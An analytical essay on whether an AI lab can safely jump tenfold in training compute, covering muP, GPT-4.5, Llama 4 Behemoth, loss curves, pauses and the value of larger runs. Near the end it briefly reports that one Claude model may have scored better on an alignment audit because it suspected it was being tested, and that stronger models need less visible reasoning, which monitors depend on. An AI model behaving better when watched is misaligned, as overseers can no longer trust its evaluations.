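In 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI published a way round this called muP, for "maximal update parametrization". It follows from how a model calculates each internal signal, which is to multiply each of n inputs by a parameter and add the results. Before training, the parameters are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows with √n. To keep the signal the same size in a wider layer, the lab scales the initial parameters in proportion to 1/√n.

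Updates push the terms in a common direction, so the terms no longer cancel. An optimizer such as AdamW moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate, so the sum changes by roughly n times the learning rate. To keep that change the same in a wider layer, the lab sets the learning rate in proportion to 1/n. The first and last layers and attention have separate rules.

With these rules in place, the settings that work best for a narrow model also work well for a wide one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining it.

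The example run's model would have 3.2 times as many parameters as the lab's previous one. If depth and width grow in proportion, each layer becomes about 1.5 times as wide, and the learning rate for most parameters should fall by about a third. This correction is small, and a lab that got it slightly wrong would probably still get a decent model.

The theory in the 2022 paper covers only width. In experiments, the settings also carried over reasonably well to deeper models, larger batches and longer runs, but those for weight decay and other protections against overfitting did not. This is a problem for the example lab if it has to repeat text, because weight decay is then one of the settings it most needs to get right.

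### Methods that help only in large runs

Small experiments can also mislead a lab about which methods to use. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for the mixture-of-experts design, which might be only 1.1 times as compute-efficient as a dense model in a run of 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

If that benefit grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, the factor would be about 1.3. A lab that tested the design at 10^20 FLOP and then jumped to 10^25 would underestimate the benefit by a factor of 3.6, while a lab that moved up one tenfold step would underestimate it by a factor of only about 1.3. On these numbers, skipping a step would cause a smaller error than relying on tests done many steps below.

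A method that lowers efficiency in small runs but raises it in large ones is harder to judge. Suppose one is 0.8 times as efficient as the standard method at 10^24 FLOP and improves by the same factor of 1.3 with each tenfold increase in compute. A lab that compares methods only at 10^24 will reject it, although it would be more than twice as efficient as the standard method at 10^28. The lab can avoid this mistake by testing each method at three or four sizes and comparing the trends, but this takes several runs per idea, and a trend measured in small runs may not continue in larger ones.

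Methods whose advantage grows with compute may be rare but very valuable. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments and earlier studies of individual improvements accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Many of the other improvements they tested helped by about the same factor at every size.

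Davidson thinks that scale-dependence only slightly affects how labs probably measure their progress. In another invented example, a lab's 2025 model used 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model used 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the lab could train a model with the new methods on 10^25 FLOP, the same amount it used in 2025. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. The correction is small because compute grew only threefold between the 2025 and 2026 models. It could be larger for the example lab's tenfold step.

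Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which also suggests that labs can find better methods without ever-larger runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with runs of that size even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

### GPT-4.5

The closest public precedent for the example lab's step is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI's team discussed in April 2025. The team aimed for ten times GPT-4's effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as extra compute. It had started about two years before the discussion, when it knew a large new cluster was coming. It spent much of that time on trial runs and on planning every part of the system, but still began the main run with problems unsolved. The team discovered only while training the model that some of its methods scaled better or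 worse than expected.

Hardware failures were frequent at first, but a software fault was more instructive. During the run, engineers were chasing several errors that looked unrelated because their symptoms differed. They voted on the most likely cause, and the culprit was the one they had thought least likely, a bug in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source library they had built their software on. Only certain data triggered the bug, perhaps once in hundreds or thousands of steps. Fixing it eliminated all the errors.

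A small test could easily have missed this bug. If the chance of triggering it is proportional to the data in each step, a test with a hundredth of the data per step would trigger it a hundredth as often. Engineers might then have blamed a single crash on a faulty chip.

The OpenAI team guessed that training GPT-4 again would take five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had needed hundreds of people and much of the company's effort. Part of the difference came from better software, since OpenAI had rebuilt its training system for GPT-4.5. One researcher, Daniel Selsam, also said that knowing something is possible makes it far easier to do. Most of the difficulty of training at a new scale seems to come the first time. The example lab might need most of two years to prepare its first run of 10^28 FLOP, and a few months to prepare its second.

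The team also said that data had replaced compute as the limit for some parts of the model. Selsam expected the next tenfold step to depend on methods that learn more from the same amount of text. That suggests a lab may struggle if it only repeats its last recipe with more chips, though OpenAI has clearly made progress on the problem since.

GPT-4.5 therefore supports the view that a lack of knowledge limits large runs, but its team was preparing a new cluster, new software and training across several sites at once. A lab that already had working software for a million chips would have less to learn.

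### Meta's Behemoth

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. Behemoth was a sparse model with 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total, and Meta was training it on 32,000 GPUs with 8-bit arithmetic. Meta had also developed MetaP, its own method for carrying settings over from small models, which it said worked across changes in width, depth, batch size and number of tokens.

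In May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the release because staff doubted the model was enough of an improvement. By July, according to *The New York Times*, Meta had finished training it, was unhappy with its performance, and was discussing whether to abandon it.

Behemoth, which people often cite as evidence that scaling up is difficult, was only a small step up in compute. Meta said its training data for Llama 4 contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion, it used about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.4 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. The larger changes were in the design. Llama 4 was Meta's first generation of sparse models, and the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed its troubles partly on a new attention method and on a change, partway through Behemoth's run, in how the model assigned tokens to experts.

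Good settings can't make up for a poor design, and a lab that changes its design and scale together will struggle to tell which change caused a problem. The example lab should therefore reuse the design of its 10^27 model, but it might not be able to, because newer chips are built for different number formats and a shortage of text may force it to change its data.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

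OpenAI's published losses for 13 models might seem to show that a lab can scale up very fast after a long delay. Pachocki released them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), partly so that labs could agree on common limits. The table's approximate values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's held-out code |
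|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR puts it anywhere from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

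We can use GPT-4.5 to estimate roughly how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better data and methods. OpenAI's team said it had achieved the intended tenfold increase in effective compute over GPT-4, and the loss fell by about 0.034. If each further tenfold increase lowered the loss by the same amount, the fall of 0.149 from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would require about 24,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-4.

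Actual compute grew far less. GPT-6 Astra, the nearest model with a published estimate, used 45 times as much as GPT-4. Data and methods would have had to supply the remaining factor of about 500. That factor could be anywhere from 200 to 2,000 because OpenAI rounded GPT-4's loss, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have used more compute than its predecessor. Even so, most of the fall in loss since GPT-4 probably came from something other than larger runs, so the curve is weak evidence about whether a lab can jump tenfold in compute.

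gw's rival explanation, that OpenAI fixed its old pretraining problems and then applied two years of research and its unused chips, fits this well. It also has an interesting consequence for the timing. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud, the model with which OpenAI supposedly solved its problems, and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the largest runs take three to four months. Two full runs would not fit one after the other in that time. Either OpenAI took one large step, or it began the later run before the earlier one had finished. In both cases it went up in scale without waiting for every lesson from the step before, which is what the example lab hopes to do. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the steps were.

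Anthropic's losses offer a partial check, because nobody has suggested that Anthropic was stuck in the same way. In Kaplan's published figures, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model had 0.225 in November. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year between the first two models and 0.043 a year between the last two, roughly twice as fast. Comparing an unreleased model with released ones may exaggerate the speed-up, because a lab usually finishes a model some time before releasing it. METR also sees a less clear speed-up at Anthropic in 2026, and suggests that OpenAI's break looks sharper partly because its loss had been so flat before. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

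The measure itself could be misleading. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have adjusted the losses for the change. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more to predict, and a model of equal quality gets a loss about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. This would explain part of the flat stretch, but not the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

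The age of the test code could also matter. More recent text covers more recent libraries and programming habits, so a model trained on it will predict recent code better. If OpenAI collected most of the test code in 2025 or 2026, newer models would have an advantage unrelated to better training. OpenAI could check this by testing the same models on older code and on ordinary prose.

METR's staff have looked into another puzzle, why two broad indexes of ability show no break in early 2026. Techkoll reports their tentative explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so scores can rise while loss barely changes. This is more about how much a lower loss improves a model's abilities than about how a lab achieves it.

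### Unused chips and pauses

If OpenAI did build up chips and ideas for two years and then used them quickly, a lab that deliberately paused larger runs might be able to do the same. This worries some people who would otherwise favour a pause. During a pause, the chips labs have already ordered would keep arriving, and researchers would keep improving their methods in small experiments. When the pause ended, a lab could scale up in one jump instead of several steps, leaving everyone else less time to react.

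A longer pause allows a bigger jump in scale. If a lab's stock of chips triples every year, a six-week pause adds about 14% to the stock and a six-month pause adds about 70%. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on roughly a seventh of the chips it had at the end of 2025, so it could make a much bigger jump than either pause would allow, just by using more of the chips it already had.

Labs can accumulate chips and methods during a pause, but not experience with large runs. A lab that stopped at 10^27 FLOP and came back with enough chips for 10^29 would know little more about training on them than when it stopped. It would be more likely to hit the kind of fault that delayed GPT-4.5, and would have more expensive chips sitting idle while its engineers looked for the cause. The overhang argument is strongest if money and chips are the main limits, and weaker if knowledge is.

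Whether a lab could skip steps after a pause depends a lot on the pause's rules. Running a new cluster at full size for one day tests the hardware and software thoroughly. With the example run's chips, that would take about 10^26 FLOP, well below the lab's previous record. A pause that limited only the size of a single run would let labs do many such tests. A pause that also limited chip purchases would leave labs with fewer chips for a larger run afterward. Investors might slow chip orders anyway if they expected the pause to last, and a lab that rented its spare chips to customers under long contracts couldn't take them back at once.

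OpenAI's experience between 2023 and 2025 is the closest thing to a real test, but the company didn't pause during those years. It trained GPT-4.5 and, if gw is right, also made other attempts that failed. Its engineers would have learned from both.

A limit on pretraining alone would also let RL continue. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast as for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If leading labs are similar, which Ivanov considers far from certain, holding pretraining fixed would at most halve the pace of progress. Once the lab resumed pretraining, it would have better RL methods to use on a larger model, so ability could jump more than the increase in compute suggests.

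### Anthropic's delay

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed a large run, the pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks. The delay is mainly meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. His essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives the dates as November 2026 to January 2027.

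Outsiders can't tell how much the delay changes. A commenter in StanislavKrym's thread asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter says Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, it will develop fewer new methods during the delay than a lab whose researchers kept working on capabilities.

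The case will probably be an inconclusive test of the overhang argument. Even if Anthropic's computing power quadruples every year, a six-week delay adds only about 17%. Public estimates of a run's compute are uncertain by a factor of three or more, so nobody outside the company could detect a difference that small. A run that starts in January and takes three or four months would end in April or May 2027. If it were ten times as large as any previous Anthropic run, the extra chips from the delay could explain very little of the increase.

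Amodei has also announced that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The wait would delay any help from those models in preparing the next run, but it wouldn't stop the company from training larger models.

### Whether AI researchers shorten the learning

AI that does research could in principle make up for a skipped step by running more small experiments and understanding them faster. The best evidence that it speeds up a lab's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

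METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's own index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

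*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that is still active, offers a different explanation for the same trend. It points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that speedup, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models show one similar speedup, in late 2025, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale RL, but later. METR itself thinks that factors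 other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research and not to AI assistance. If the jump accounts for much of the acceleration, AI's share of it may be well below 80% for the period as a whole, although AI could still explain most of the faster growth since.

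None of this directly measures how quickly a lab learns to train at a new scale. Much of Anthropic's progress came from runs below 10^26 FLOP, so METR observed a lab improving its methods at a fairly modest scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the assessment doesn't rule out a slowdown if labs couldn't increase the size of their runs, though he counts METR's failure to find any bottleneck as evidence against one.

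AI can help the example lab by designing experiments, searching through logs, and looking for bugs like the one in PyTorch at any hour, but it can't make a 100-day training run finish in 50 days. Suppose a lab normally spends 150 days preparing each step and 100 days training. If AI doubles the speed of preparation, the step takes 175 days instead of 250. Even if preparation took no time, the step would still take 100 days.

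A large run also takes chips away from experiments. If OpenAI had 7 million H100-equivalents, the example run would use 84% of its research chips. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, research labour would then have to become about 4.5 times as productive to keep progress at its usual pace. Doubling productivity would make up less than half of the lost progress.

### Checks before and during the run

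The example lab can start by testing its forecasts on a result it already knows. It would fit a curve to only its runs up to 10^26 FLOP and check how well the curve predicts the loss of its finished 10^27 FLOP model. This takes almost no compute if the lab kept the results. If the forecast misses by less than a fifth of the improvement expected at the next step, the lab has good reason to trust the curve for another factor of ten. If it misses by more than the whole improvement, the lab should find out why before scaling further. The check works best if the smaller runs used the same recipe as the 10^27 run.

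An intermediate run would be a better test, but whether there is time for it depends on how many chips the lab already has. A run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would take 30 days on all 1.16 million GPUs, which would fit into the 80 days of preparation if the lab had every chip on the first day. With 350,000 GPUs, it would take about 100 days, so a lab that was still collecting its chips would have to skip it.

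The lab could then treat the first days of the main run as a trial. After five days, the run would have used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half as much as the lab's previous record. Researchers could compare the loss with that of smaller runs at the same stage. If it deviated clearly from what they expected, they could stop the run, losing five days and 5% of the planned compute. The trial would not reveal problems that appear only late in training.

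Outsiders have much less information. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. That chart would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods and show how big OpenAI's steps in 2026 were. Davidson asks labs to publish how well their new methods perform with the previous year's compute, which would show how much of their progress depends on scale.

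Labs could also regularly forecast the loss before a run begins, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, deposit the forecast with an outside auditor, and publish it with the result, even for runs they abandon. A lab would learn far more about the risk of skipping a step from five or ten such forecasts, for steps of different sizes, than from the histories of GPT-4.5 and Behemoth.

OpenAI's loss curve will be a simpler test of whether the fast pace lasts. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. The unreleased model is at 0.732. At the pace OpenAI has kept since February 2026, it would reach that range between late January and March 2027. At the old pace, it would get there in spring 2028 at the earliest. If OpenAI used up two years of stored research and spare chips in 2026, as gw's account implies, the loss should start falling more slowly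 before then.

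## Whether the larger run is worth making

Even if a lab could finish a 10^28 FLOP run in time, it would still have to decide whether the model would be worth the $10 billion to $21 billion needed to rent the chips.

### What ten times the compute does to the loss

The Chinchilla formula gives a first estimate. With DeepMind's constants it is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and with the constants that Epoch AI later fitted to the same data it is

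loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

At the Chinchilla ratio, the parameters N and the tokens D each grow by a factor of √10 when compute grows tenfold. In DeepMind's version of the formula, this divides the second term by 1.48 and the third by 1.38, and leaves the first unchanged.

| Step in compute (FLOP) | Fall in loss, DeepMind's constants | Fall in loss, Epoch AI's constants |
|---|---|---|
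| 10^25 to 10^26 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| 10^27 to 10^28 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| 10^28 to 10^29 | 0.017 | 0.009 |

Each step takes ten times the compute of the one before and lowers the loss by about 70% as much. An extra operation in the step to 10^28 therefore lowers the loss by about a fourteenth as much as one in the step to 10^27. The table assumes that all the training text is fresh, so a lab that has to repeat much of its text should expect smaller reductions.

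### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A fall of 0.024 could reflect a large improvement on hard tokens, because it is an average over every token and most are easy to predict, such as the end of a common word. If the whole improvement came on the hardest 1% of tokens, the model would give the correct token there about ten times the probability it gave before, or four times with Epoch AI's constants.

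Long tasks also magnify small improvements. Suppose a task has 500 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step wrong 1% of the time succeeds in 0.7% of attempts. Cutting the error rate to 0.8% more than doubles the success rate, to 1.8%, even though the change would barely show on a test of single steps.

Pachocki argues more broadly that loss matters because most of the techniques that make a model useful draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. But Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, who replied to OpenAI's chart that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The example lab can forecast its loss fairly well, but it will have to guess what the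 model can do.

Past models allow a rough guess. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which gave each model a single number for ability. GPT-4 got 1.60 and GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the effective compute, got 2.09.

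The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so the difference of 0.49 equals 11 months of progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues also related ability to METR's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. By their formula, a gain of 0.49 units makes the horizon about six times longer. That would be a large lead, since the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another when Ho and colleagues wrote. But the estimate probably overstates the benefit of size, because GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4 and also had better post-training.

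### Size against reinforcement learning

OpenAI tried both routes at about the same time. The losses and index scores in the table come from Kaplan's article, as reported by 机器之心. The abilities are estimates by Ho and colleagues.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Ho and colleagues' scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
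| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 both beat it with pretraining no better than GPT-4o's. If Epoch AI is right that o1's additional training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, OpenAI got more from a small amount of RL than from a much larger model. GPT-5 later reached 2.65 with a smaller training run than GPT-4.5's. The two scales agree partly because they share a method. Anthropic's index is its own version of one that Epoch AI built from the work of Ho and colleagues.

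The 2024 speed-up in AI progress, which coincided with reasoning models, suggests the same thing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster.

None of this is a fair test of a larger model with the same RL, because OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with the training that turned GPT-4o into o1. The first large use of RL also produced an unusually big improvement for the compute it took, and a lab that has already put a lot of compute into RL can't expect the same gain again.

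Anthropic's Mythos is better evidence that size helps. It came with a jump in ability, and in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd points out that it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. Price is weak evidence of size, though, because a company short of chips may charge more. Todd also thinks Anthropic could not keep making such gains at that rate, because this one brought forward improvements that would otherwise have come later.

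Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's newest models show ability rising as loss falls. Between August and November 2026, the loss of its unreleased models fell from 0.238 to 0.225 and their index scores rose from 175.8 to 186.3. Yet from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose by 4.7 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. Anthropic was also improving its RL throughout, so the figures don't show how many points each 0.01 drop in loss adds.

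### Serving the model and learning from it

At 2 FLOP per parameter, the example run's dense model would need 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP to generate one token. On an H100 running at 10% utilization and rented for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, a million tokens would cost roughly $75 to $150, compared with $24 to $48 for the lab's previous model. A sparse design would lower both figures. Generating about 540 trillion tokens would take as many FLOP as training the model.

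A lab normally avoids this by training a smaller model for longer. Under Epoch AI's version of the formula, a model half the size would reach the same loss with 45% more compute and would cost half as much to serve. But it would need about 530 trillion tokens, well above the central estimate for all public text. A lab short of text is therefore more likely to build the larger model, which few customers can afford.

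The extra size also makes RL more expensive. Each attempt at a task costs 3.2 times as much as it did with the old model, so a fixed RL budget covers less than a third as many attempts.

Even if the lab doesn't sell the large model, it can use it to train a smaller one, either on the text the large model generates or on the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Meta planned Behemoth partly for this purpose. The model from the example run could generate 10 trillion tokens in about a week on the chips that trained it, even at 10% utilization, and the lab could reuse those tokens to train every later model.

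*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this kind of teaching, usually called distillation, is the main reason the cost of serving a given level of quality has fallen about threefold a year. If so, some progress in small models that looks cheap depends on someone having paid to train a large one. A lab that counted only the revenue from its largest model would then undervalue that model. But rivals can also train on the model's answers, so a lab that releases the large model won't keep all of the benefit.

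### The case for waiting

Methods improve while the lab decides. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in

ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years

or about 15 months. By early 2028, the lab could match the December 2026 version of the example run with 10^27 FLOP, on the same 116,000 GPUs it used last time, for $1 billion to $2 billion.

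Others think progress is slower. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months in pretraining up to 2023. Dario Amodei guessed fourfold a year in 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate about 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that post-transformer improvements to the core learning method have totaled less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

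| Estimate | Improvement per year | Wait for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core methods only | 1.3-fold | 9 years |
| Epoch AI, pretraining to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 22 months |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4-fold | 20 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |

Much of the spread between estimates comes from what each one includes. Ho and colleagues compare benchmark scores, which RL and better data raise, whereas Epoch AI's older figure is based on how well models predict text. Some methods also help more in larger runs, so an estimate that spans a period of rapid growth in compute may count the growing benefit of an old method as new progress each year.

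*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Amodei's figure may involve double counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The lab may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider sees only more chips at the usual utilization. Anyone who multiplies the growth in chips by the lab's figure counts the same improvement twice. The same can happen when a new chip supports smaller number formats and researchers get training to work with them.

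The post tests its account against nanochat, a small open project that spent $73 to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that cost about $43,000 to train. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, which might break down into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 1.9-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess by someone who admits to having no experience training language models, and a comparison at GPT-2's scale would not capture methods that help only in large runs. The example lab can use better data and better RL as well as better learning methods, so 15 to 27 months is a more useful range for its wait than nine years.

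At sixfold a year, the lab would pay an extra $9 billion to $19 billion to have the model 15 months sooner. A company with Anthropic's recent revenue, about $17 billion a quarter, would have to earn 11 to 22% more over those 15 months to cover it, even before the cost of serving the model. That is a large increase for one model to bring in, but it isn't absurd if the model is clearly the best available. A lab that waits for the cheaper version will also face stronger competing models when it releases it.

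### How long a run should last

The same reasoning limits the length of a run. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and its run takes L years. The run has to use the chips and methods that existed when it began. If the effective compute that the lab can command grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L delivers an amount proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

The first factor increases as the run gets longer, and the second decreases as the start gets earlier. Their product is largest when L = 1/g. If a run is longer than that, a lab that started later would have the better model on the same day.

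Epoch AI made this argument in 2022. Its estimates of progress in hardware and software put g at a little over 0.8 a year, which gives a limit of 14 to 15 months. When it also included growth in budgets, the limit fell to about six months, according to its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

Faster progress lowers the limit on run length. If methods improve sixfold a year and hardware gives 30% more operations per dollar, g is 2.05 and the limit is just under six months. If methods improve at the same rate but the lab's computing power triples each year, the limit is about four months. A hundred-day run is within all of these limits.

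The limit on run length is soft. A run twice the ideal length still delivers 74% as much effective compute as the ideal run. A lab can also improve some things during a run, such as the data mix, and apply its latest RL at the end.

Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and projected that runs would reach its assumed one-year limit around 2029. Without this growth in length, the compute of the largest runs would have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold.

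The example lab would need only about 320,000 GPUs to reach 10^28 FLOP in a year-long run. But if training methods become six times as efficient each year, it could have an equally good model on the same day by waiting almost nine months and then using the same chips for a hundred-day run with the newer methods. In the meantime, it could use the chips for experiments or to earn revenue.

### Kaplan's account

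In a December 2026 article, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that pretraining loss is now a much better indicator of a model's ability than the total compute of its training run. These claims seem to conflict with his view that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A lab could depend entirely on compute and still have little use for a giant run, because most of its compute goes to other work. 机器之心 lists experiments, synthetic data and RL as the uses he has in mind. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, costs $100 million to $210 million. Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter, so such a run would take at most about half a percent of a year's compute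 spending at that rate.

His colleague Sam McCandlish expects that as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, capabilities may advance faster even if training runs hardly grow, 凤凰网 reports. He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. If he is right, a lab with ordinary methods would need more compute to reach the same capabilities, so Anthropic's example would be a poor guide for it.

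Other estimates also give algorithms the larger share. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they account for 60 to 80% of progress. The share depends on how fast runs grow. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the largest runs grow fivefold, efficiency supplies 53% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. If runs grow only as fast as the record run size has since early 2025, it supplies 80%. The share from algorithms is therefore large partly because labs chose, or were forced, to enlarge their runs slowly, and it doesn't measure what a tenfold larger run would have achieved.

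Kaplan sees value in strong pretraining because it may improve alignment. He compares four Claude models that went through the same round of post-training, using an automated audit for misaligned behaviour in which a lower score is better. The scores improve as the underlying model gets larger and stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He attributes this to more capable pretrained models generalizing better from their alignment training, while heavy RL can amplify any flaw in the thousands of environments where a model trains. He calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to suspect it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

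This is part of his case against limiting pretraining loss alone. A lab under such a limit would turn to a smaller model with very intensive RL, which he thinks is the more dangerous combination. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. A lab could also make its measured loss look worse with little harm to its business, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, since no customer pays for a low loss.

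Kaplan acknowledges a safety argument against larger runs. OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which monitors rely on reading. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will improve too. A larger model might be easier for the example lab to align but harder to monitor, and it would be unwise to assume either effect before testing for it.

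### Compute as the source of better methods

A lab that finds a method six times as efficient can apply it to a run of any size. If a model's ability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency, a lab with better methods still gains from a larger run, and a competitor that has both will be ahead of a lab that has only the methods. Finding better methods also takes compute for experiments.

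Whitfill and colleagues turned this into a model of what happens if compute grows more slowly. They let METR's time horizon depend on A × C, and let A improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute for experiments. The constant β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a steady rate only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving one halves the other.

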